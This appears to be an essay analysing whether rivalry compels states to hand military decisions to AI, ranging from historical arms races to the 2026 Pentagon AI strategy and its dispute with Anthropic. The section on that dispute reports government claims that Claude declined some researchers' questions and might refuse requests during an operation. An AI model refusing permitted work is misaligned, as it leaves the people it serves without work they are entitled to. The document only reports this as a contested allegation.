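| Policy | Cost | Chance that West conquers East |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the drones | $4 billion | 2% |
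| Buy defences, such as guns and interceptors | $9 billion | 2.5% |
| Join an alliance | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Accept the risk | nothing | 6% |

Copying is avoidable, since the cabinet could adopt any of these policies tomorrow. If East had no engineers and nobody would sell it the drones, copying would be the only one it physically couldn't adopt. Many small countries may be in that position with the most advanced AI.

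Whether every alternative is worse depends on what East values. Suppose the cabinet would pay up to $2 billion to remove each percentage point of risk. Copying then costs the equivalent of $8 billion, the alliance $6 billion, accepting the risk $12 billion and buying defences $14 billion, so the alliance is the best option. But the alliance requires East to host foreign troops, and if the cabinet dislikes that as much as losing $3 billion, copying is better by $1 billion. If the cabinet then adds $2 billion to copying for the danger that the drones will attack the wrong people, the alliance is best again. Before that last addition, a minister could truthfully have said that every alternative to copying was worse. That would be a poor reason to say that East was forced, because the same is true whenever someone picks the option they prefer.

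Survival is a stricter test. Every policy leaves some danger of conquest, so East isn't forced to copy just because the alternatives are risky. The test is how much more dangerous they are than copying. Defences or an alliance would add half a percentage point to the danger, while doing nothing would triple it. East may therefore be forced to do something, but not to let software choose targets.

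The answer changes if nobody will ally with East and West has so many drones that, even with defences, East would face a 30 per cent chance of conquest. If copying the drones cut that chance to 5 per cent, a cabinet that wanted to keep the country independent would have to copy them, and it would be reasonable to call East forced. The compulsion claim can therefore be true of a particular state, but showing this takes evidence that the defences fail, that no ally will come and that the copied drones work. A defence ministry that wants the drones will usually have studied only whether they work.

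East's leaders may feel forced in either case. If the air force chief presents only two options, copying the drones and doing nothing, ministers will leave the room convinced that they had no choice. A historian explaining the decision would have to mention that conviction, but it would be evidence of how the ministers were briefed rather than of East's position.

If East relies on an alliance, its ally may protect it with autonomous drones. East would then keep its own officers in charge by depending on a country that lets machines choose targets. The alliance is still a real alternative for East, but it may not reduce the number of machines choosing targets along the border.

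### The plea of necessity

On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his parliament that German troops were entering neutral Belgium. He admitted that this was wrong and promised to make amends after the war, but said that necessity knows no law and that France could wait but Germany could not.

Germany had created much of that necessity itself. Its general staff planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, and in 1913 it had stopped updating its plan for a war against Russia alone. On 1 August 1914, when the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain would keep France out of the war, he told the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east. Moltke said it couldn't be done, because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The general in charge of the railways was so offended that he later wrote a book to show that it could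 have been done. Moltke had called the change physically impossible when it was at most very dangerous.

International law now makes the plea of necessity hard to win. In 2001 the International Law Commission, which drafts rules for the United Nations, concluded that a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the state had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one, or if it helped cause the situation. In 1997 the International Court of Justice had rejected Hungary's plea for abandoning a dam it was building with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, partly because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

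By that standard, East must show that it had no alternative, not just that every alternative was worse. If it had signed a treaty against autonomous drones and then bought them to save $5 billion on defences, its plea would fail. It would have a case if it had no ally and no working defences, West's attack was imminent, and it had not driven its allies away. Without such a treaty, East would need an excuse only for what the drones did, not for buying them. If they attacked a market, necessity would hardly help, because the laws of war already allow for military necessity and don't let a state plead it again.

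A moral plea can be judged more generously, but it depends on the same facts. A government can claim to have done the right thing if it had to delegate to keep its country free, but if it wrongly believed that it had to, it can claim only an honest mistake, which excuses it to the extent that it tried to find out whether the belief was true. East's ministers, for example, could have asked the air force chief what interceptors cost. Governments often say that survival is at stake when it isn't, and realists are sometimes the first to object. Jervis notes that most realists opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they thought the United States could protect itself and its allies even from an Iraq with nuclear weapons.

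A good plea also excuses only what the danger required. Even if East had to field drones that choose their own targets, it may not have had to fly them over towns, skip a year of tests or keep them after West withdrew its own. A leader may also have an excuse that her state lacks. If East has no allies because the previous prime minister insulted them all, his successor still faces the choice he left her, but much of the blame belongs to him.

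### Pressure that nobody intended

When a bank clerk hands over money at gunpoint, we blame the robber, but nobody plays that role in structural pressure. *Notes on Waltz* describes a structural cause as a set of constraints that explains a pattern, rather than as a result somebody intended. West may have automated its drones only because it was short of operators.

Pressure that nobody intended can still excuse what people do. Aristotle discussed sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Any sensible person would do this to save the ship, though no one would do it in fair weather. The sailors are excused because they are in danger and have no other way to stay afloat, so it doesn't matter that nobody sent the storm.

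Unlike sailors in a storm, rival governments create much of the pressure on each other. West says that East's new defences forced it to build more drones, and East says that West's drones forced it to buy the defences. If we accept both excuses in full, neither government is responsible for an arms race that both saw coming. It seems fairer to excuse each government for what it couldn't safely avoid and hold it responsible for what it did beyond that, such as making a false report about the other's forces or ignoring an offer of talks.

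On that basis, a middle power can often plead necessity more convincingly than a great power, because it did less to create the pressure and has fewer ways to relieve it. Poland can't make the United States, Russia and China limit autonomous weapons. In 2000 Waltz thought the United States was strong enough to ignore structural pressure. That may no longer be true, but what the United States builds is a large part of the pressure on everyone else, and the same is true of China. The two might be able to stop together even if neither could safely stop alone. A government that pleads necessity should therefore be able to say what it proposed to its rival and how the rival answered.

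## Whether states have matched their rivals' weapons in the past

If anarchy forces states to keep up with their rivals, history should show threatened governments copying whatever wins wars, suffering when they don't, and arming when their rivals arm. Scholars have looked for these patterns in armies, navies and defence budgets going back to the 1600s. Some governments, however, knew of a rival's weapon, or could have built one first, and chose to do without it.

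### The mass army

The political scientist Barry Posen made one of the best historical cases that states imitate their rivals in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993). A mass army fills its ranks with ordinary citizens and can replace heavy losses without falling apart. France raised the first one. According to *Levée en Masse*, a history of the decree, the revolutionary government ordered a general call-up on 23 August 1793, after a defeat at Neerwinden revived fears of invasion. Posen, quoted in *War and Nationalism* (2015), thought this army depended on a political revolution that stressed the equality of all Frenchmen, but he attributed its spread to competition between states.

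Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, and by 1814 Prussian reformers had opened the officer corps to commoners and made nearly all young men liable to serve. After Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, the French made military service universal in principle. They also expanded schooling, explicitly to reverse the defeat, as Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) point out in *Testing Clausewitz*. Kings had long feared arming their subjects, so a king who did it was probably under real pressure.

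A government can't learn from defeat alone what it should copy, however. Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) traces how France, Prussia and Britain gave up foreign mercenaries. In 1792 Prussia was moving the other way, exempting more of its own subjects from service. Its captains preferred to send native soldiers home on leave and keep the foreigners under arms. At Auerstedt, one of Prussia's two decisive defeats in October 1806, about 48,000 Prussians lost to 26,000 Frenchmen, so superior numbers can't explain the French victory. Avant blames an incompetent Prussian commander, princes who each insisted on a separate command, and a king who thought using spies was beneath him.

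A sensible government might have concluded that it needed better generals and a smaller, more professional army, and conservative officers argued for roughly that. The reformers won because they already had a plan for a citizen army and because the military aristocracy was split. They had also had time to think, since according to *Battle of Jena* (Soefje, 2025), Prussian officers studied the French wars throughout the eleven years of peace before 1806. Those years of study seem to have changed the army less than one day of defeat did.

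Britain waited much longer. It fought Napoleon successfully in Spain with many foreign soldiers, and it was still trying to hire mercenaries for the Crimean War in the 1850s. The war secretary, Edward Cardwell, introduced short enlistments on the continental model only after that war had gone badly and Prussia had shown the strength of its army. He kept service voluntary and had to promise to save money.

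A realist would again say that Britain was outside the military competition on the continent, and that it built a mass army once it had to fight there in the First World War. Avant replies that realists would have explained a British citizen army in 1815 just as readily. If the theory is compatible with both dates, it can't explain why Britain built its army at one rather than the other. Waltz never claimed to explain timing, but the claim that a state must delegate decisions to AI once its rivals do is about timing.

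Armies may also grow alike without copying each other. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses the army sizes of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 to test for changes after 1789, when the French Revolution began, after 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in combat, and after 1970, when cruise missiles were maturing. Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, but the French Revolution made no significant difference. Once the analysis included the length of each country's railways, the date 1859 no longer mattered, which suggests that railways caused the growth. Before trains could bring supplies, an army of a million men would have used up the food in the surrounding country and starved.

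Cederman and colleagues examined battle deaths in 118 wars involving major powers since 1495 and found a shift towards bloodier wars between 1770 and 1810, before railways carried troops. They attribute the shift to nationalism, after ruling out population growth and new weapons. This is compatible with the findings of Onorato and colleagues, who studied the size of armies rather than battle deaths. Onorato and colleagues also found that railways enlarged armies more where literacy, their stand-in for nationalism, was higher.

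If the argument about railways is right, much of the growth in armies came from a technology that every great power acquired at about the same time. Some of those powers would then have built larger armies even without responding to their neighbours. Similarly, armed forces that adopt AI within a few years of each other may not all be responding to their rivals. The great powers also later gave up the mass army, so a practice that looked compulsory in 1900 lasted little more than a century.

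### Three armies in South America

Argentina, Brazil and Chile offer a cleaner test, because they imported their military methods from Europe and could choose among several models. Resende-Santos (2007) used their archives to extend Waltz's theory, which he thought should predict which states copy which others. Under the extended theory, a state facing a serious threat should copy on a large scale, from whichever army has done best in war.

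Chile began in 1885, when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to train its army. It had just beaten Peru and Bolivia, but victory hadn't made it safe. Over the next thirty years it copied German conscription, officer schools and staff organisation. In a review excerpted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall credits Resende-Santos with showing how far each country acted from fear of the other two. He adds that the land they won in war made them less secure by making their neighbours more hostile. This closely matches Herz's description of the security dilemma.

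Argentina took about a decade to respond. According to *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, a chapter of the same book, a lack of money was not why it kept its old army while facing Chile. Argentina's economy grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1870 and 1914, which made it one of the richest countries in the world. In 1896 its war minister warned that "It is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". Argentina had conscription by 1901, and by 1914 it was the strongest military power on the continent.

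Brazil was the slowest of the three countries to copy a foreign army, even though its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak its own army was. Civilians distrusted the military, and the governments of Brazil's states were strong enough to obstruct conscription. *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estaduniense* (2016) traces how Brazil turned after the First World War to the French, who had won it, and later to the Americans. All three countries eventually copied successful armies, as the theory predicts. But Brazil lagged behind its neighbours for decades and neither of them invaded it, no doubt partly because it was so large.

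Brazil found it easier to buy modern warships than to build a navy that could run them. It ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day, from British yards and had them within a few years. Argentina ordered two of its own to restore the balance, and then so did Chile. In November 1910, only months after the Brazilian ships arrived, their crews mutinied against flogging and pointed the guns at Rio de Janeiro until the government gave in.

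Kirkendall notes that copying also weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run, even though civilian governments had introduced the reforms. A government that strengthens its military because it fears its neighbours can therefore lose control over it.

### Who can copy, and who copies for show

Horowitz tried to explain such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that whether a country or armed group adopts an innovation depends mainly on what it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. A state may therefore want to match a rival but lack the money, or have officers who won't accept a new way of working.

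Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its admirals afterward mostly used carriers to support battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as their main striking force. The Soviet Union never built a carrier fleet to match the American one and relied instead on submarines and missile-armed bombers, even though Waltz thought a superpower in a two-power contest had the strongest reason to match its rival.

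Suicide bombing is cheap, so money can't explain which groups adopt it. Horowitz found that many younger groups took it up, while established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had developed their own methods over many years, did not. Software that takes decisions away from officers may also be cheap to buy but require large organizational changes. Dall'Agnol's *From Offsetting to Emulation* (2022) reports that Russia's attempts at military reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 achieved no fundamental change. The successful reform began in 2008, just after a short war with Georgia that Russia won clumsily.

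Governments may also buy weapons they don't need. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argued in 1996 that a developing country may acquire supersonic jets for much the same reason as a flag and a national airline, because people expect a modern state to have them. A squadron can make a state look modern even if it has few trained pilots and no likely enemy. Their statistical evidence was preliminary, and in practice status and fear are hard to separate. Brazil's dreadnoughts, for example, both impressed foreign visitors and alarmed Argentina.

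Their argument is a problem for Waltz because armies would grow alike whether they were following a fashion or responding to competitive pressure. One way to tell the difference is to look at what else a government buys. If it is afraid, it should also spend money on mines, spare parts and training, which bring little prestige. If states with no serious enemies buy the jets as readily as states that face a threat, the threat probably isn't the cause.

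### How often states die

The worst penalty a state can suffer under the theory is elimination. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted how often this has happened, treating a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, about fifty of them by force. A government in 1900 therefore had good reason to think its country might disappear.

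But location set the dead states apart more than weak armies did. Fazal found that the states in most danger were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, so each has a reason to seize it first. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939 for roughly this reason. Copying German methods probably wouldn't have saved Poland, and the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union annexed a year later, had even less chance.

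Since 1945, conquest has almost stopped eliminating states. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, but an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest lasting exception. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States in particular has supported. Others would give more weight to nuclear weapons or the difficulty of ruling a hostile population. The decline happened without a world government, so anarchy alone can't explain why conquest eliminated more states before 1945.

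Realists point out that some states survive only because they adapt in time. Ukraine would probably not have survived Russia's 2022 invasion with the army it had in 2014. Fazal also argues that the norm against conquest encouraged strong states to replace their victims' leaders instead of annexing their territory. A state that falls behind in AI may still lose a province or have its government replaced, but the historical record gives it little reason to expect that it will cease to exist.

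### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, tried to describe arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is North's stock of arms, y is South's, and dx/dt is how fast North's stock is growing. k measures how strongly North reacts to South's arms, a measures how strongly the expense of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm even if South had no arms. The second equation has the same three terms for South.

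The two sides' arms levels stabilize if ab is greater than kl, and otherwise they keep growing. If South adds one extra unit of arms, North eventually adds k/a units in response. South then adds l/b units for each of North's, which comes to kl/ab units. When ab is greater than kl, this is less than 1, so each round of reactions is smaller than the one before and the buildup levels off.

Take a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. If k = l = 0.5, one extra unit comes back as 0.25, then as about 0.06, and so on. Neither stock changes any longer when x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, which gives x = y = 2. If k = l = 1.2, the extra unit comes back as 1.44 and then as 2.07, and the two sides never settle. Starting from nothing, each side's stock develops like this:

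| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 268 |

The two columns differ only in how strongly each side reacts, and one state that reacts weakly can be enough to stop a race. If North adds two units for every one of South's, but South adds only 0.3 for every one of North's, kl is 0.6 and their arsenals settle at 7.5 and 3.25 units. North ends up with more than twice as many arms as South, which South may or may not be able to tolerate.

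Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A runaway arms race in his model therefore comes from habit, and doesn't show that governments that stopped to think would have had no alternative.

Lewis Fry Richardson tested his arms race model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other between 1909 and 1913. The data points lay almost exactly on a straight line, but there were only four of them. Later researchers had more data but less success fitting the model. Studies of American and Soviet spending often found that a country's own budget from the year before predicted its next one better than its rival's budget did. The economists Paul Dunne and Ron Smith reviewed this work in 2007 and found few stable patterns in how countries reacted to their rivals' spending, with India and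 Pakistan among the more convincing pairs.

Tests of whether states respond to danger in general give realists more support. In 2012 William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett published a study of 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. They estimated each country's yearly risk of a deadly clash with another state, then compared that risk with its military spending. Spending rose by about 3 per cent for each extra percentage point of risk. A country whose risk went from 2 to 7 per cent would spend about 16 per cent more, which is a real response but far short of matching a rival's weapons.

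All these tests measure military spending. Two armies can spend the same amount while one leaves decisions to officers and the other leaves them to software, so no study of budgets can show whether states copy each other in delegating decisions.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, but more than sixty years later there are nine.

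Several of the nine nuclear-armed states followed a rival. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. India exploded a device ten years after China did, and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, within weeks of a new round of Indian tests. These cases are strong evidence for matching. But dozens of other countries could have built a bomb, and some of them had dangerous neighbours. Sweden, which had the Soviet navy across the Baltic, worked on a bomb but gave up in the 1960s. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Taiwan faced a hostile nuclear power across the strait, but pressure from its own protector, the United States, stopped its programme.

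Argentina and Brazil, the dreadnought rivals of 1910, each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. Brazil was by then overtaking Argentina, which, according to structural theories, should have increased the danger of conflict. The political scientist Luis Schenoni describes how Argentina instead gave up competing and made concessions on nuclear capabilities, defence technology and trade. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

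Defensive realists can explain most of this, since the states that held back usually had a protector or no nuclear-armed enemy. Kennedy's forecast was also a warning, and it may have proved wrong partly because governments took it seriously and negotiated the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. The number of nuclear-armed states may not stay at nine. Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, suggests that other states may conclude from the war in Ukraine that they need their own nuclear deterrent.

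Biological weapons are a harder case for both realists and their critics. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs unreliable in battle, and the United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It also did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

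Soon afterwards the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it was under Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

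The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong example for realists of the danger of trusting an agreement that nobody can check. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the American renunciation of such weapons was a trick. But the United States went without them for twenty years while its main rival built them, and came to no visible harm. For most of that time it didn't know what the Soviet Union was building, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would have behaved if it had known. Even after 1989, though, when it knew more, it didn't restart its own programme. It could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from matching the Soviet biological ones. A state without a nuclear deterrent might have decided otherwise.

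### Perimeter

Around 1980, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. American submarine missiles were becoming more accurate, and in late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners thought these could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. Perimeter, the system they built in response, went on duty in 1985 by most accounts.

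Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who described it publicly in 1993, and from Soviet veterans such as Valery Yarynich, whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In outline, they describe these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on. In peacetime it stayed dormant.
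2. Sensors measured light, ground tremors and radiation, to establish whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.
3. The system tested its links to the General Staff. If these still worked, the generals kept the decision.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could then fire without any action by their own crews.

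Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. Machines established that an attack had taken place and that nobody senior was left to respond, and no official would have been able to check these findings in time. People switched the system on and gave the final order. Soviet designers had also considered a version with no officers in the bunker, but the leadership rejected it. Still, the officers would have had nobody to call and no information except what the system showed them. They had orders to launch, though nobody can know whether they would have obeyed.

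Yarynich defended the system, arguing that it made war by mistake less likely. Leaders who expected retaliation even if they were killed could wait when a warning was doubtful, instead of firing before the missiles landed. On this view, Soviet leaders gave a machine part of the decision to retaliate so that they would not have to rush the decision to launch on a warning. The danger was that a nuclear accident and a communications failure might coincide while the system was switched on.

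The United States also feared a strike that would kill its leaders, but it prepared differently. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a general in the air at all times, in an aircraft from which he could order a launch if Washington was destroyed. From 1967 it also had command rockets, but no known system in which sensors transferred the authority to use them. The two governments had matched each other's missiles for years, yet they relied on machines to different degrees in planning for such a strike. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could neither deter the Americans nor push them to build one like it.

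## Whether rivalry explains the military and government use of AI today

The Soviet Union hid Perimeter, but governments now show off much of their military AI in parades, budgets and press releases, so we can also test the compulsion claim on what states did in 2025 and 2026. If the claim is right, four patterns should appear:

1. Adoption follows rivals' advances: governments give AI more decisions after a rival pulls ahead.
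2. Limits fall when rivals advance: rules that keep people in charge weaken once a rival does without them.
3. The least secure states delegate most.
4. Similar states converge: states in similar positions divide decisions between people and software in similar ways.

Other causes can produce some of these patterns. If software became cheaper, for example, many states would adopt it at about the same time whether or not they feared each other. The reasons governments give are also imperfect evidence because, as Tirpitz knew, naming a foreign rival helps win funding.

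### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a memorandum on AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), which the Trump administration renamed from the Defense Department in September 2025, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". The department also tells its staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what people intend.

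This sounds like the compulsion claim, but the memorandum doesn't name China or Russia or mention anything either has built. It says that the United States already leads its adversaries and must extend its lead. A classified annex may say more about rivals, but on the public evidence the United States isn't catching up with anyone. Mearsheimer's theory can explain this better than the usual compulsion claim, since he expects great powers to seek a margin of superiority. But if the leader moves first to avoid losing its lead, its rivals can more plausibly claim to be responding than it can.

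The memorandum attributes the speed of the race to innovation by American companies. It calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That timetable depends on when firms such as OpenAI and Google release products, not on what the Chinese army does. The Lokmat Times reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* says he also argued that the department had used too little AI and needed more for efficiency as well as for fighting.

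Two of the memorandum's seven leading projects are mainly for office work. One gives AI models to the department's three million personnel, and the other develops software agents for routine tasks. Three other projects concern fighting. One tests new tactics with AI, one improves simulations, and one develops agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The battle management project comes closest to delegating decisions to AI, although the memorandum describes part of its purpose as decision support and doesn't specify which decisions the agents may take.

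The department also created its own pressure to use AI. It will measure how much people use its AI systems and decide which ones to fund based mainly on measures of use and effect. Officials will review the budgets of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI or autonomy. If a colonel adds a targeting program to an exercise to protect its budget, she is responding to a department rule, though her superiors may record the change as progress in a race with foreign powers.

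### The parade in Beijing

China gave a clearer example of a rival's advance on 3 September 2025, when its army paraded uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing. The New York Times reported in April 2026 on the American drone effort that followed. On those two dates alone, the sequence fits the first prediction.

But the American effort had begun earlier. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build drones that would fly beside crewed fighters, and one of the two prototypes flew a week before the parade. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered faster purchases of small drones. The parade may have brought these programmes more money and urgency, but it can't have started them.

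Rivalry may still have started these programmes. Hicks said that Replicator was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Waltz would recognise this as balancing against China's overall strength. It isn't a response to China delegating decisions to AI, which Hicks didn't mention as the problem. Chinese military writers studied the American third offset strategy closely, and in its 2019 defence white paper the Chinese government said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Each power has therefore plausibly sped up the other's military AI.

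American officers could learn little from the parade about delegation to AI, since most of the uncrewed weapons passed by on lorries. An aircraft without a cockpit may still have a pilot a thousand kilometres away. Officials who assumed that the aircraft would fight without human control were either guessing or relying on intelligence that the public can't see.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

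Governments publish some of their limits on delegation, so these should be easier to track than delegation itself. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when using these weapons. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

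China's armed forces improved enormously between 2012 and 2023, and Russia used drones in Syria and Ukraine. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nevertheless kept the phrase about human judgment and added requirements about the ethical use of AI. This is only slight evidence against the second prediction, because the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon could respond to a rival without removing the phrase.

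The 2026 memorandum doesn't mention the directive, but it sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is department policy, so the board might be able to waive it under a broad reading of that power. The memorandum also orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. If the human-judgment rule weakens as a result, it will do so while the department says it is ahead.

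### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum was less cautious about limits set by companies. It required officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), these covered "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

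Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but current models weren't reliable enough. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

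Rivalry explains little about the department's objection to the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, since that ban gives no foreign power an advantage over the American army. It could explain the objection to the ban on autonomous weapons, because a department that expects to fight such weapons may want to build its own. But the law of war doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so allowing "any lawful use" mainly moves the decision about autonomy from the supplier to the department. A government might object to a contractor who can veto its plans even if it had no enemies.

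The reasons the government gave in court were mostly of this second kind. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two incidents the government cited. Researchers at one agency had found that Claude wouldn't answer some of their questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused requests during a military operation. This concern is serious, but it is about a supplier's reliability and would apply equally to an army whose enemy used no AI.

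Anthropic sued under two different laws and got two different answers:

- On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. It found that the designation was invalid under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that it unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. The court barred the government from enforcing it.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought that it does.

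Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority saw no connection between the order and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). While the ruling stands, contractors that use Claude in their work for the department risk breaking their contracts.

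The exclusion is hard to reconcile with a desperate need to keep up. The memorandum demands "the latest and greatest AI models", and within two months the department moved to exclude one of the country's leading suppliers. The department could answer that other suppliers would fill the gap, and that a model that may refuse an order in battle is worse than a slightly weaker one that won't. OpenAI did announce a deal for classified work just after the deadline passed, but it said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If that account is accurate, the department was willing to accept something close to the two limits when it agreed with the contract's wording.

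Some have argued that the American government would be disarming unilaterally if it went without Mythos, another Anthropic model. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to it. The argument is a persuasive case for having such a tool, because a bank or a navy whose enemies can quickly find flaws in its software needs to find them first. But officials can use Mythos to find flaws and still decide for themselves which to repair and whether to attack anyone. Calling it unilateral disarmament also assumes that a rival has a similar weapon and will keep it, which needs evidence. By the same reasoning, the department partly disarmed itself by choice when it excluded Claude, another leading model.

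### Whether the public's objections weaken

The limits a democracy sets on military AI may depend partly on what its voters will accept. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments on whether Americans would support autonomous weapons. He gave randomly chosen groups different information about the weapons. Among people given none, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. People who were told that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. Support also rose among people who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

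Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found majority opposition to autonomous weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had led people to the answer. She said he had told them about the weapons' possible advantages, but not about civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also noted that half of the respondents still opposed the weapons after hearing the arguments for them. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had told some groups the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He added that most people know little about the subject, so what they hear from politicians and campaigners shapes their views.

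Carpenter is probably right that a survey of this kind doesn't measure the public's conscience. Horowitz's method is better suited to testing the second prediction, about how opinion changes when people learn of a rival. But his reply also supports constructivists, because if opinion changes when people are told about a rival's weapons, it will change whether or not the rival has them.

Later surveys found similar shifts. Brookings reported in 2018 that 30 per cent of adult internet users wanted the United States to develop AI for war and 39 per cent didn't. If adversaries were already doing so, 45 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. The 2,000 respondents were older and more often male than the population, according to C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about the robots of war* (2018). In 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults about AI-enabled weapons, and support rose from 39 to 53 per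 cent if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In both surveys the increase was about one American in seven, which is enough to change which side is larger, though most people's views stayed the same.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The paper concludes that worries about security can override moral opposition. That is a natural reading of the result for rivals, but the result for allies complicates the link with rivalry, because Americans have little reason to fear British weapons. Some respondents may have thought that a weapon must be acceptable, or useful, if friendly democracies were building it.

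The same experiment found that news of foreign competition didn't reduce support for international limits on AI in war. People can, without contradiction, want their country to have a weapon if others do and still prefer that nobody had it. A player in an assurance game has the same preferences, and a government that wanted to negotiate limits could appeal to them.

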